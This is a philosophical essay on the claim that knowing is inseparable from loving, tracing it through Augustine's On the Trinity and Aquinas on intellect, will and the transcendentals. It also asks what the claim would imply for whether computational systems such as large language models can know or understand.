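# Whether Knowing Is Inseparable from Loving, and What This Means for Machine Intelligence

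## What the claim says and the words it uses

A long line of Christian thinkers has held that knowing and loving are inseparable, meaning that whoever comes to know a thing is also in some way drawn to it as good. Defenders usually appeal to Augustine (354–430), the North African bishop whose writings shaped Western theology. Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), a Dominican friar who explained in detail how the mind and the will are related. The idea has recently returned in arguments about artificial intelligence because, if knowing is partly loving, a machine that only calculates may not know anything.

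New Polity's *Balthasar and the Machine*, an essay in a Catholic magazine, states the claim compactly: "Coming to know something, for man, is never merely a computational reality." Its author argues that because the true and the good belong together, "our knowing is always also an act of love." The essay comments on *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican note on human and artificial intelligence that Equator's *To Dwell in Possibility* dates to January 2025. The author attributes the claim to Augustine but cites no text of his, in the body or in the notes, so a reader cannot tell which of Augustine's ideas the author has in mind, or whether Augustine meant it to apply to all knowing.

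Just before the claim, the essay quotes *Dilexit nos*, a papal letter in which Francis (2024) rejects the idea that feeling and practice are merely effects of "the data of knowledge". In the letter, that line is part of a discussion of how a person sets their life in order through the *Spiritual Exercises* of Ignatius Loyola, a sixteenth-century programme of meditation, rather than a theory of cognition.

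### Four versions of the claim

Taken literally, the essay's sentence is a very strong claim. It covers all knowing, and it is about what knowing is, not only what causes it. But people can use much the same words to mean weaker things, and it is easy to shift from one meaning to another.

The starting claim is that desire begins and directs every inquiry, so without it no one would come to know anything. Francis quotes a version of this claim from an interpreter of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger: "Without deep emotion, thought cannot begin." Suppose a woman hears a rattle under her car, needs the car for work on Monday, and spends an evening tracing the noise to a loose heat shield. If she hadn't cared about the car or the job, she would not have looked. But the claim implies nothing about what her knowledge consists of once she has it. She could lose the job, stop caring about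 the car, and still know where the rattle came from.

The constitutive claim is that love is part of every act of knowing, not only its cause. The same woman glances at a station clock and sees that it is ten past four. On this view, her glance already includes some welcoming of the truth as a good thing to have. Without that welcome, she would have only a record of the time, such as a camera might make, and not knowledge. The essay's wording ("always", "is") expresses this version of the claim. It is also the hardest version to support by example, because any case in which love accompanies knowing fits equally well with the two being separate things that occur together.

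The domain claim is narrower. It holds that some things, such as persons, moral goods or God, can be fully known only by someone who loves them. It does not apply to facts such as the boiling point of water. Suppose a boy says that school was fine, and his father knows that it was not, but an inspector with the boy's complete file cannot tell. Part of the difference is the time the father has spent with his son. According to the domain claim, however, an observer who spent as much time with the boy but did not love him would still miss things.

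On the completion claim, knowledge without love is real but incomplete, and it becomes complete when the knower also loves what she knows. A piano student might correctly label every voice in a fugue but find the piece tedious, then come to love it ten years later without learning any new facts about the notes. On this view, her original analysis was knowledge, but it was incomplete. *Dilexit nos* also has language close to this. Francis writes that whoever grasps a reality with the heart knows it "better and more fully". He also cites the medieval theologian Bonaventure for the idea that the knowledge that Christ died for us "does not remain knowledge" but becomes love, which implies that the knowledge exists first.

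The domain and completion claims both depend on the idea of knowing something "fully", but the word means something different in each. Under the domain claim, the unloving person misses something that is there to be known, whereas under the completion claim he may miss nothing, but his own relation to what he knows falls short.

An objection therefore has to specify which of the four claims it disputes. Someone who hears a crash outside the window knows that something has happened without having inquired. This counts against the starting claim, if that claim is meant to cover all knowledge, but doesn't affect the other three. Aquinas allows for such cases. In New Advent's *Question 82. The will*, an English text of part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he holds that every movement of the will follows some apprehension, but not every apprehension follows an act of will. A con artist who understands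 his victims perfectly and wishes them ill is a problem for the domain claim, but not for the starting claim, since greed led him to study them. A clerk who knows the tax tables and cares nothing for them is a problem for the constitutive claim, if his indifference really is an absence of love, but his case is compatible with the completion claim.

This independence has limits. The constitutive and completion claims conflict, because the completion claim allows for knowledge without love and the constitutive claim rules it out. Anyone who asserts both must mean a different kind of love in each. And if the constitutive claim is about love for the thing known, not for truth in general, the con artist is a counterexample to it too.

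### Love, appetite, intellect and will

The constitutive claim is plainly false if love means a warm feeling, since hardly anyone feels warmth on learning the time. Aquinas also uses the word in a wider sense. In the New Advent text on the will (article 5, reply 1), he distinguishes love as a passion, which arises with "a certain commotion of the soul", from love as a simple affection without commotion. The passion belongs to the part of us that responds to what we sense. The simple affection is an act of the will, and in that sense he ascribes love even to angels and to God. But University of Notre Dame's *The Passions of Love and Hate (ST 1-2, ques. 26-29)*, a set of notes on Aquinas, points out that *amor*, the general Latin word for love, most properly names the passion and applies to the will only by extension. So love in this tradition is an inclination towards something as good, and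 it can be a bodily passion or a calm act of the will.

Appetite, the broader term, means any tendency of a thing towards what suits it. CCEL's *Whether the appetite is a special power of the soul?*, another article of the *Summa*, explains that some inclination follows every form, a form being what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Fire's form, for example, inclines it to rise. Things without knowledge have only the inclination of their own nature. An animal also takes in the forms of other things through its senses, so it can want what it perceives, as a dog wants the meat it smells. Human beings can also grasp what is good in general terms, and the appetite that follows this grasp is the will.

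Movement begins with love at each of these levels. In New Advent's *Question 26. The passions of the soul in particular*, Aquinas speaks of "natural love" even in a heavy body, whose weight inclines it towards the centre. In beings with awareness, he says, a good thing first changes the appetite so that it is pleased with the thing, and this change is love. Love leads to desire, which is movement towards the thing, and then to joy, which is rest in having it. This order matters for the four versions because the starting claim is about desire. Desire for an answer ends when the answer arrives, but a person can go on loving a truth after she has stopped seeking it.

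Aquinas also holds that to love is to wish good to someone, and he distinguishes love of the good we wish for from love of the person we wish it to. We love wine in the first way and a friend in the second. A scholar may love knowledge as other people love wine, as something to have, and that is enough for the starting claim. When the domain claim concerns persons, it seems to require the second kind, the love of friendship, because even a con artist loves what his victims can give him.

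Intellect is the power to grasp what things are, and will is the power that draws us to them as good. Aquinas contrasts them by where their acts end. When someone understands a thing, an idea of it forms in the mind; when someone wills it, he inclines to the thing itself, as it exists outside him. One apple can be the object of both. According to the article in CCEL, what we apprehend and what we desire are the same in reality but differ in aspect, and Aquinas takes this difference to show that there are two powers. This already raises some doubt about the essay's "because". If everything true is also good, as medieval philosophers held, then a person could love whatever she knows, but it takes a further argument to show that she does love it in the very act of knowing it.

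### Computation and understanding

A computational system is one whose relevant activity we can fully describe as transforming representations by a procedure. A programmer may have written the procedure, or the system may have acquired it in training, as large language models (the systems behind chatbots) do. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses an internal pattern that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern becomes active when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, in another language or in a picture. It emerged without anyone programming it, because telling that bridge from others helps the model predict the next word. When the researchers forced the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

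This definition of computation leaves open whether computing systems can love and whether a human brain is one of them. If we defined computation as manipulating symbols without love, we would be assuming an answer to the question about machines rather than arguing for one.

"Understanding" is harder to define. It usually means more than knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows that it is raining just by opening her eyes, but has little idea why it is raining. People use the word in at least three senses, and a computational system may do well on one and badly on another.

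In the performance sense, understanding something means doing well at the relevant tasks. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, imagines two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, and gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But the table fails for times it doesn't include, while the formula still works, so even someone who cares only about performance has to decide which performances count.

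Many people would nonetheless say that the formula was ahead all along, because it captures how distance depends on time. They take understanding to be a grasp of reasons, or of how things depend on one another. The philosopher Alison Hills applies this idea to morals, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person may accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but she does not yet understand why it is right if she cannot draw further conclusions from that connection. Definitions of this kind need not involve feeling. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that an agent understands a property of a system when the agent contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stays stably coupled to the system and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current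 machine learning systems often meet this standard, though in a fragmented way that falls short of the scientific ideal.

The remaining sense is felt insight, the experience of grasping something. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, describes a smoker, Jane, who has known all the facts about smoking for years but quits only when a colleague develops lung cancer. He also describes a reader who has checked every line of a proof but sees why the conclusion follows only after many readings. Neither change consists in learning a relevant new fact. Bourget argues that conscious experience explains the difference better than any change in the inferences a person can draw. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt, however, holds that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and psychologists have found that people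 often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they do not. Such findings are a good reason not to treat the feeling as proof of understanding, but they do not show that experience plays no part in it. Felt insight is still not love, since a person can see clearly that a proof works and not care for it.

The difference between the starting claim and the constitutive claim also appears in a secular example from Chen and colleagues, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The girl may have to experience love before she can understand it. But they suggest that the experience might only be how she builds a mental model of love, and that her understanding would then consist in the model.

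### The further premise about machines

None of the four versions, by itself, yields a conclusion about machines. For that, the argument has to run roughly as follows:

1. Knowing, in some sense, requires love, in some sense.
2. No machine can love in that sense.
3. So no machine can know in that sense.

The New Polity essay separately asserts the second premise, drawn from *Antiqua et nova*, that AI "lacks this capacity for knowing-as-loving". Whether this is true depends on the kind of love meant. If natural love is enough, a computer has it as much as a stone does. If love must be a passion, the second premise is much easier to grant, but the first is hard to believe, since Aquinas's God knows everything and has no passions. The argument requires love to be a calm act of the will, and machines' lack of emotions does not settle whether one could have that kind of love.

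What the argument shows about machines also depends on which version of the claim is its first premise. On the constitutive claim, machines know nothing. On the domain claim, they could know chemistry but would fail to know persons, moral goods and God. On the completion claim, their knowledge would be real but unfinished. The starting claim may not exclude them from anything, because the desire that sets a machine to work might be someone else's. Aquinas similarly says that natural things seek what suits them because of an apprehension in their maker rather than in themselves.

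## Augustine on how desire leads to knowledge

The New Polity essay credits Augustine with the view that knowing is always also loving. He comes closest to this view in *On the Trinity*, a fifteen-book work from the early fifth century. In Books IX to XI he describes how someone who wants to know a thing comes to know it, and he gives desire, will or love a part at nearly every stage.

Augustine studied how desire leads to knowledge for a theological reason. Christians believe that God is one being in three persons, Father, Son and Holy Spirit, and that human beings bear God's image. So Augustine looked in the human mind for three things that are distinct yet one. In New Advent's *On the Trinity (Book IX)*, an English translation, he proposes the mind, its knowledge of itself and its love of itself. The knowledge corresponds to the Son, whom the Gospel of John calls the Word, and the love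 corresponds to the Holy Spirit. But in Christian doctrine the Father begets the Son but not the Spirit, so Augustine has to explain why the mind begets its knowledge but not its love, although both come from it. He does this by describing how people search for things and find them.

Many of Augustine's arguments about the mind begin from ordinary experience, and a reader can assess them without accepting the doctrine of the Trinity. This helps answer the suspicion that he gave love a role in thinking only because he needed a third item to match that doctrine. Brachtendorf, in *The Structure of the Human Mind According to Augustine*, defends a philosophical reading, on which Augustine tries to keep matters of faith out of his analysis of the mind.

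### The unknown word

In New Advent's *On the Trinity (Book X)*, Augustine opens with a puzzle about students. He holds that no one can love a thing he is wholly ignorant of, yet students seem to love what they do not yet know, or they would not work so hard to learn it. Book VIII had already raised the same puzzle about God. As DeVendra (2011) reconstructs it in *Inquiry as Impulse in Augustine's De Trinitate*, a person must love God to come to know him but cannot love him without knowing him, so it seems that no one could do either.

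To work out the puzzle, Augustine imagines a man who hears the word *temetum* and asks what it means. Augustine then considers what this man loves. He doesn't love the three syllables, because he has already heard them and has nothing more to learn about the sound. He also already knows that they mean something, since he wouldn't have asked about a mere noise. And he can't love the meaning, because he doesn't know what it is.

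Augustine answers that the man loves a good he already knows, which is understanding what people say. The man can see how fine it would be to understand every language, and how badly people need to share their thoughts, without which a crowd would be "worse than utter solitude". He wants to know what *temetum* means because that is a small part of this good. If asked why he cared, he would reply that he might hear or read the word again and not understand it.

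Augustine explains other learners in the same way. Nobody would take up rhetoric without knowing at least that it is the science of speaking. A man who cannot read but has seen someone write to a distant friend already knows the result he wants, and he studies to achieve it. Even a person who is curious about everything loves something he already knows, which is knowing itself. Augustine thinks it more accurate to say that such a person hates unknown things than that he loves them, since he wishes there were none. He also notices that the desire to learn depends on hope. Few people try to learn all languages, because almost everyone despairs of doing so, but hardly anyone is too lazy to ask about an unfamiliar word in his own.

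At the end of the story, the man learns that *temetum* is an old word for wine that people no longer use. He may think he needs it to read old authors, but if he has no use for their books either, Augustine says, he may decide that the word is not worth remembering. At that moment he knows what *temetum* means. He still loves understanding speech, but he sees that knowing this word doesn't help him do that. Anyone who holds the constitutive claim must say that he still welcomes the answer in some weaker sense, even while dismissing it.

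Scholars disagree about where the puzzle comes from. DeVendra traces Augustine's definition of inquiry, an "impulse for finding out" (*appetitus inveniendi*), to the Stoics, whose version Augustine found in Cicero. The Stoics thought that nobody acts without an impulse and that an impulse arises only under certain conditions. If DeVendra is right, Augustine is asking a psychological question about what makes a person start looking. *There is No Searching for the Self*, an article about self-knowledge in Book X, instead traces the puzzle to the worry in Plato's dialogue *Meno* that one cannot search for something entirely unknown. The *temetum* example fits the Stoic background better, since it raises the question of why the man bothers to ask. The worry from the *Meno* fits the later part of Book X, in which the mind looks for itself.

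### From appetite to love

At the end of Book IX (chapter 12), Augustine says that a thing can be knowable before anyone knows it, and that when someone does come to know it, the knowledge is born from both the knower and the thing. A search usually comes first. Augustine calls inquiry "the desire of finding", and this desire stays "in suspense" until the seeker finds the thing sought. It does not seem to him to be love of a known thing, since the person is still trying to know it, but he considers it something of the same kind. He is willing to call it will, because everyone who seeks wants to find, and when the wanting is strong he calls it study.

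Augustine compares the new knowledge to a newborn child. The desire for it existed before the birth, so the desire cannot be the child, and this is how Augustine explains why the mind does not beget its love. Once the mind has the knowledge, the desire "becomes the love of the thing when known", which holds the knowledge and joins it to the mind. When the woman in the earlier example finds the loose heat shield under her car, her wish to locate the rattle becomes a kind of satisfaction in holding the answer. *The Love of Truth & the Truth of Love* (Collins, 2022) quotes a line from Book XV in which Augustine repeats the idea: "what had begun as a questioning appetite ended as an enjoying love."

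Augustine's account strongly supports the starting claim, but it is weaker support for anything further. He describes what happens to a desire once it is satisfied, but he does not argue that the knowledge would stop being knowledge if the love faded.

Read alone, the chapter also seems to break Augustine's own rule, because the seeker desires an answer he does not have. Brachtendorf argues that Augustine left the matter open on purpose and settled it in Book X, where the desire for knowledge is always guided by something already known. Gioia (2005) similarly writes in *God loved and known through God in Augustine's De Trinitate* that a kind of "knowledge-before-knowledge" must start the search. Gioia connects it with Augustine's doctrine of illumination, in which the mind judges things by standards that it sees in the light of an eternal truth above it. The man who asks about *temetum* sees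 in that light how good it is for people to understand one another.

If so, desire cannot come before all knowledge. Every search needs a desire, and every desire needs some knowledge to direct it. If people got all their knowledge by searching, no one could begin. Some knowledge must therefore come without a search. In Book X, Augustine remarks that we know the things that come into our minds of their own accord, but we don't usually say that we have found them out, because we were not looking for them. So he supports the starting claim for inquiry, but not for everything a person knows. Aquinas's rule that every movement of the will follows some apprehension stops the same regress.

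### Attention in seeing and remembering

In New Advent's *On the Trinity (Book XI)*, Augustine extends the role of the will to cases in which nobody seems to be inquiring. When someone looks at a stone, he distinguishes the stone, the seeing of it, and the attention that keeps the eyes on it. The seeing is a form that the stone impresses on the sense of sight. It lasts only while the stone is in view, much as a ring dipped in water shapes the water only until it is taken out. The attention belongs to the mind alone, since a man who goes blind can still want to see.

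Augustine treats this attention as an act of will. The will turns the eyes to the stone before the person sees it, and controls how long they stay there. But the stone determines what the person sees, including whether it is grey or red.

Memory works similarly. After the stone has gone, a likeness of it remains in memory, and the will turns the mind's inner sight towards that likeness. Here too, the will depends on what is already remembered. Augustine says that to try to remember what he ate for supper yesterday, he must already remember that he had supper, or at least that there was a yesterday and that people eat supper in the evening. The man who asks about *temetum* likewise must know part of something in order to want to know the rest.

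The best evidence that attention matters is an experience Augustine says he had very often. He would read a page or a letter, realise he did not know what he had read, and start again. His eyes had followed the words, but his will was on something else, so his memory did not take them in. He compares this to a man who walks deep in thought and cannot say afterwards where he has been. The man must have seen the road, or he would have had to feel his way along it.

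It is unclear what Augustine thinks the inattentive walker lacks. Many scholars take his "outer vision", the combination of stone, sight and will, to be ordinary perception. Brower-Toland (2020), in *Perception in Augustine's De Trinitate 11*, argues that outer vision alone is never conscious, and that a person consciously sees the road only when memory and inner sight are also working. On this interpretation, every conscious act has three components: an object, the soul's gaze, and the will that directs the gaze. This is a constitutive claim of a sort, because it makes the will part of the act and not just something that came before it.

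But this claim is about will, and getting from will to love takes a further step. Augustine says that the will which joins eye to object can be "so vehement that it can be called love, or desire, or lust", which suggests that he would not use those words in milder cases. He may also mean something less than deliberate choice by attention. His usual word for it is *intentio*, which Lane, in *The role of intentio in Augustine's understanding of the soul's ascent*, describes as a "volitional and tensional activity" of directing the mind. But according to Karfíková (2021), in *Attention in Augustine*, the word's most basic meaning is the soul's life-giving presence in the body, which becomes more intense when it concentrates on something. In this basic sense, *intentio* may be closer to being alive than to wanting something.

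Even if every act of will counts as love in Aquinas's wider sense, it may not be love for the thing seen. Augustine gives the example of someone who looks at a window in order to watch the people passing outside. The will to see the window rests in seeing it, but only as a foot rests on the ground between two steps. He adds that fear, like desire, directs the eyes, and that the stronger the fear, the more distinct the image. Someone who keeps his eyes on a dog that might bite him presumably loves his own safety rather than the dog.

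The will also leads people into error. Augustine writes that no one has seen a black swan but anyone can imagine one, because the will forms a false image by combining a shape from one memory with a colour from another. In Book X he describes a worse case, in which people have thought so long and so fondly about bodily things that they take their own minds to be bodies, such as fire, air or the brain. Gioia concludes that Augustine blames the will when sense and memory go wrong. This is a problem for the claim that love turns a mere record into knowledge. If will and love are just as active in a mistake, their presence cannot be what makes something knowledge.

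### Knowing what we hate

Augustine connects love most closely to knowledge through his idea of an inner word, a thought that the mind forms before putting it into Latin, Greek or any other language. In Book IX, he says that every such word "is conceived by love". This love may be charity, by which we love creatures for God's sake, or the kind of desire by which we love them only for themselves. In chapter 10, he asks whether all knowledge is a word or only knowledge that we love, and raises the difficulty that we also know things we hate.

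His answer depends on separating three uses of "word". People use it for sounds that take up time, syllable by syllable, whether spoken aloud or only thought. They also use it for anything they know and can recall and define, even if they dislike the thing. And they use it for what the mind conceives and is pleased with. Augustine illustrates this last use with two New Testament sayings, which show that people can say the same syllables with or without embracing what they mean. Paul writes that no one can say "Jesus is the Lord" except by the Holy Spirit, but Jesus warns that not everyone who calls him Lord will enter the kingdom of heaven.

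In *De Trinitate*, Augustine defines only this last kind of word as "knowledge together with love" (*cum amore notitia*). The phrase defines a kind of word, not knowledge itself, so it isn't the constitutive claim, though it sounds like it. If all knowledge included love, "together with love" would add nothing, and Augustine would have no reason to ask whether only loved knowledge is a word. He also says that some things that touch the mind "only reach the point of being known" and never become words of this kind.

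Augustine then says that when we rightly condemn something we hate, we approve of the condemnation, and so the condemnation becomes a word. We dislike the vice but not our knowledge of it, as he writes: "I like to know and define what intemperance is". Similarly, a grammarian is glad to know what a solecism (a mistake in grammar) is, although as a grammarian he condemns anyone who commits one. In the next chapter, Augustine adds that condemning the lack of a good quality amounts to praising the quality.

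This is a good reply to the simple objection that a doctor who hates cancer and knows a great deal about it has knowledge without love. Augustine can answer that she loves knowing about it, and very likely she does. But his examples all concern people with expertise, who have some reason to value the definition of a fault. Suppose a man clearing out his late father's desk reads a letter and learns that his father had a second family. He hates what he has learned and wishes he had never learned it, but he still knows it.

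Collins offers a way to apply the rule even to this man. He reads Augustine as holding that every judgment is a form of affirmation, and that no judgment is truly ours unless we approve of it. The man does accept that the letter is true. But if approval means only this, then saying that he loves his knowledge only means that he takes it to be true, which nobody would deny. The claim is more interesting only if his acceptance is a response to truth as something good. Perhaps he generally prefers knowing the truth to being deceived, but Augustine gives no argument in this chapter that such a preference is part of each thing a person knows.

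Scholars read the chapter differently. W. G. T. Shedd, who annotated the English version, calls it obscure in a note and suggests that a mind reveals its nature by what it hates as much as by what it loves. Brachtendorf thinks the reply about intemperance cancels the restriction. Since people like conceptual knowledge as such, he argues, any of it can be a word, and the inner word is not the basically ethical idea that Ulrich Duchrow had thought it was. To make this work, Brachtendorf distinguishes two kinds of love. One is a drive to know, which moves the mind to form any thought, and the other is the attitude a person takes to what he is thinking about, which can be morally right or wrong. On his reading, the first kind is present in all thinking as the force that produces a thought, which extends the starting claim from inquiry to thought in general.

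Cavadini (1997), in *The Quest for Truth in Augustine's De Trinitate*, gives love a larger role. He holds that only loved knowledge becomes an inner word, which a person can then express, and that the love is part of the word. So people cannot pass on what they know without passing on what they value. Children whose teachers prize correct speech above truth learn that preference along with their letters. Cavadini writes that "there is no knowledge which is not in some sense 'intentional'." His argument is persuasive about knowledge that someone puts into words, but it does not obviously apply to what a person holds in memory without expressing, which Augustine also counts as knowledge.

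Gioia goes further, arguing that Augustine leaves no room for a neutral will, so knowledge is either damaged by covetousness or set free by the love that God gives. But damaged knowledge is still knowledge, and Gioia himself reports that, for Augustine, the light of truth touches even people who live sinfully, and they sometimes make correct moral judgments. The love Gioia describes makes knowledge whole, which fits the completion claim better than the constitutive one.

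In Book IX, Augustine also treats knowledge of God as coming first and love as bringing it to its full form. He says that knowing God makes us better, above all when we also love this knowledge as it deserves, and that it then becomes a word and a kind of likeness to God. The puzzle from Book VIII, where a person has to love God in order to know him, is better evidence for the domain claim.

### The mind's knowledge of itself

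Augustine does treat knowing and loving as inseparable in one case, the mind's knowledge of itself. In Book X, after explaining how students can seek what they do not know, he asks how a mind can seek to know itself. He first tries the answers he gave for students. The mind might have heard a report of itself, or see how beautiful self-knowledge would be, or simply love knowing. He rejects all of these, because a mind that knows what knowing is has learned it from its own knowing, and a mind that is looking for itself knows that it is looking. He concludes that the mind must have known itself all along but had not been thinking about itself, just as a man expert in both grammar and medicine does not forget his grammar while thinking about medicine.

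Augustine says that the mind has always known and loved itself. It did not gain this knowledge by searching, and its love came neither before the knowledge nor after it. We hardly notice this love, he explains, because we feel love most when we lack something, and the mind is never without itself. For Brachtendorf, the whole account rests on this self-knowledge and self-love, which always include each other and underlie the knowledge that we seek and find.

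The constitutive claim has only a narrow basis in these books. It rests on the mind always being present to itself, so that the knower, the known and the lover are the same. None of this is true when a woman checks the time on a station clock. Later writers who cite Augustine for the view that all knowing is loving need a further argument to get from the mind's knowledge of itself to knowledge like hers.

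## Aquinas on the true and the good, and on how intellect and will move each other

New Polity's essay relies on a link between truth and goodness that Aquinas explains in much more detail than Augustine does. Aquinas also explains how the intellect, which seeks the true, and the will, which seeks the good, act on each other. Neither explanation establishes the essay's conclusion.

### How the true and the good are related

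Medieval philosophers held that a few properties, including being one, being true and being good, belong to everything that exists, whereas most properties, such as heaviness, belong only to some things. These few are called the transcendentals because they belong to things in all ten of Aristotle's categories, the highest kinds into which he sorted things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Transcendentals*, Philip the Chancellor gave the first systematic account of them around 1225, about when Aquinas was born.

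In *Question One* of his *Disputed Questions on Truth* (*De veritate*), Aquinas asks what the words "true" and "good" could add to the word "being". He follows the Persian philosopher Avicenna in holding that being is the first thing the intellect conceives. Nothing can be added to being from outside, since whatever was added would itself be a being, so another word can only express something that "being" leaves unsaid. Aquinas uses "thing" to express that a being, taken by itself, has an essence, and "one" to express that it is undivided. "Something" expresses that it is distinct from other beings. To explain "true" and "good", he needs something that can correspond to every being, and he finds it in the soul, which Aristotle said "in some way is all things". "True" expresses a being's agreement with the soul's power to know, and "good" expresses its agreement with the soul's power to desire.

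Aquinas holds that truth is mainly in the intellect, but that a thing such as a stone can also be called true, just as we call a medicine healthy only because it makes an animal healthy. A thing is true because an intellect can conform to it, or because it conforms to its maker's intellect, as a house conforms to the builder's plan.

"True" and "good" each describe a relation, and in question 21 of *De veritate* Aquinas says that the relation adds nothing real to the thing. A stone, for example, does not depend on our knowledge of it, though that knowledge depends on the stone. A thing is true because it can perfect an intellect through its form alone, which the mind receives without taking in the thing itself. It is good because it can perfect something through its actual existence, as an end. A hungry man gains knowledge by learning exactly what is in a loaf, but he has to eat the loaf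 to be fed.

Aquinas holds that "true" and "good" are each convertible with "being", meaning that they apply to the same things but differ in meaning. In *Question 16 Truth*, from the *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that "true" is convertible with "being" because each thing is knowable to the extent that it has being. In *De veritate*, he bases his argument about goodness on desire. An end is something that things seek when they lack it and love when they have it. Existence meets both conditions, because what does not yet exist tends in some way towards existing, and what exists holds on to its existence as hard as it can. He concludes that everything that exists is good just by existing.

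Aquinas distinguishes the goodness a thing has by existing from the goodness a man has by being just or chaste, so a con artist has the first kind however badly he lives. *Question One* includes the objection that fornication is true but not good. Aquinas replies that fornication, though evil, has some being and can conform to an intellect, so truth extends to it. It would have only as much goodness as it has being, so it could still be a bad thing to do.

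The argument from existence also leaves open who finds the thing good. A tapeworm's existence is good for the tapeworm, which does all it can to go on living, but a doctor who identifies one under a microscope need not be drawn to it. Aquinas also relates goodness to the soul's appetite, so he may think that a person could find something to want in any being. Even then, the doctor could love the tapeworm but would not necessarily do so.

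The true and the good differ in meaning, and Aquinas argues in *Question 16 Truth* (article 4) that the true comes first in thought. The true relates to being directly, whereas we call a thing good only insofar as its being is in some way complete and therefore desirable. Knowing also naturally comes before desiring. The intellect first grasps being, then that it understands being, and finally that it desires being.

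In *De veritate*, Aquinas adds that from another point of view the good comes before the true, because more things seek it. Stones and plants seek what is good for them, but only beings with the power of cognition can have the true. Within a mind the true still comes first, so the passage does not show that love comes before knowledge.

### The missing premise

The essay's argument, in Aquinas's terms, seems to be this:

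1. Whatever a person knows is true.
2. Whatever is true is also good.
3. So whoever knows a thing loves it.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises show that what she knows is good, but not that its goodness affects her. In *Question Twenty-Two* of *De veritate*, Aquinas notes that the same fire warms the air because it is hot and lights it because it is bright, but the air's capacity for warmth is not its capacity for light. Someone on the far side of a valley can see the fire without feeling its heat. In the same way, a person might know a thing through its truth without its goodness moving her.

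The argument needs a further premise, that whoever knows a thing thereby grasps it as good, and whoever grasps a thing as good loves it. The New Polity essay moves from the tie between truth and goodness to love in a single sentence, without supplying this premise. Aquinas comes closest to it in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, where he argues that God has a will. In Thomistica's *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of that work, he concludes that a mind that understands good "must, as such, be a mind that wills good." This supports the idea that we love what we grasp as good, but it doesn't show that every act of knowing grasps its object as good, which the essay also needs.

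Aquinas denies that every act of knowing presents its object as good. In CCEL's *Whether the will is moved by the intellect*, an article from the second part of the *Summa*, he says that imagining something without judging it useful or harmful does not stir an animal's appetite, and "so neither does the apprehension of the true without the aspect of goodness" move the will. In *De veritate*, he says that the existence of a line or a number is good, but that mathematicians study lines and numbers in abstraction from their existence and so do not consider their goodness. He also says that we can define being without thinking of good, even though no being lacks goodness.

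*Question Twenty-Two* also makes an argument about appetite in general. If having a likeness of a thing in the mind were enough to make an animal tend towards it, Aquinas says, the animal "would have to tend to whatever it knows"; a sheep that saw a wolf, for example, would want the wolf.

A defender might instead look to God for the missing premise. In God, truth and goodness are one, and Aquinas says in the same question that all knowers implicitly know God in whatever they know and that all things implicitly seek God in whatever they seek. But when a person knows something without seeking it, only the claim about knowing applies.

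Perhaps we love the truth about the thing we know, rather than the thing itself. Aquinas counts truth as a good because it perfects the intellect. He also says, in the CCEL article on appetite, that each power of the soul has a natural appetite for its own object, as sight has for seeing. So the intellect is naturally inclined to truth before anyone decides to pursue it, and every act of knowing satisfies that inclination. If we call this inclination natural love, as Aquinas's widest use of "love" allows, then even the man who reads his father's letter and wishes he had not has a kind of love.

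This seems to be Aquinas's best support for the constitutive claim, but sight has the same sort of inclination towards colour, and a stone has one towards the centre of the earth. If such an inclination is love, then love is not special to knowing. Nor is it the person's love. Elsewhere in *De veritate*, Aquinas contrasts the intellect's inclination with the man's own inclination, which is his will. He gives the example of a man who is pleased with an opinion until arguments bring his intellect to assent to the opposite, which fulfils his intellect's natural inclination but is not what he wants.

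### How intellect and will move each other

Although Aquinas separates the two powers, he thinks they constantly affect each other. In *Question One* he borrows Aristotle's image of a circle, in which a thing outside the soul moves the intellect, the thing as known moves the appetite, and the appetite reaches back towards the thing. In the fourth article of New Advent's question on the will, he explains how this works by distinguishing two ways of moving something.

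For Aquinas, the intellect moves the will as an end does, by attraction, as a prize moves a runner. The good that a person understands attracts her will. The will moves the intellect by setting it to work, acting as an agent, which pushes or alters something, as a hand moves a door. The will can do this because it is concerned with good in general, while each of the other powers has its own particular good, as sight has colour and the intellect has truth. Aquinas compares the will to a king who looks after the common good of the kingdom and so directs governors who each look after one city. In the same way, the will can direct the intellect, the senses and every other power of the soul, except those, such as growth, that are not under our control.

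Aquinas explains in *Question Twenty-Two* why the will, rather than the intellect, pushes the other powers of the soul to act. A thing acts through its real existence, and in the intellect things exist only as thoughts. The heat in a fire warms a room, for example, while the heat in someone's mind does not. The will is directed to things as they exist in reality, so it can bring about changes in them, including in the soul's other powers.

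In the CCEL article on whether the intellect moves the will, Aquinas explains how each power can move the other without a vicious circle. He distinguishes the exercise of an act from its specification. Whether an eye sees at all is a matter of exercise, and whether it sees white or black is a matter of specification. For thinking, exercise is whether one thinks, and specification is what one thinks. The will moves the intellect to exercise its act, and the intellect specifies the will's act by presenting it with an object, so each moves the other in a different respect.

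Suppose a student bets a friend ten pounds that there is a largest prime number. That evening she decides to read Euclid's proof that there is none. Her intellect has presented settling the bet as good, and this attracts her will. Her will then sets her intellect to work on the proof, so she opens the book and brings her thoughts back when they wander.

Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of them divides it exactly. But every whole number greater than 1 is divisible by some prime, so there must be a prime that is not on the list. Since this works for any finite list, no such list contains all the primes.

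Once she has followed this, she can still close the book or think about something else, but she can't keep the proof in mind and go on believing there is a largest prime. In CCEL's *Whether the act of the reason is commanded*, also from the *Summa*, Aquinas says that we can always command ourselves to pay attention and use our reason, but that it is not in our power to grasp the truth or to withhold assent from the first principles of reasoning. In the New Advent text he extends this to demonstrated conclusions. She is free to doubt such a conclusion until she sees how it depends on the principles, and then she necessarily assents.

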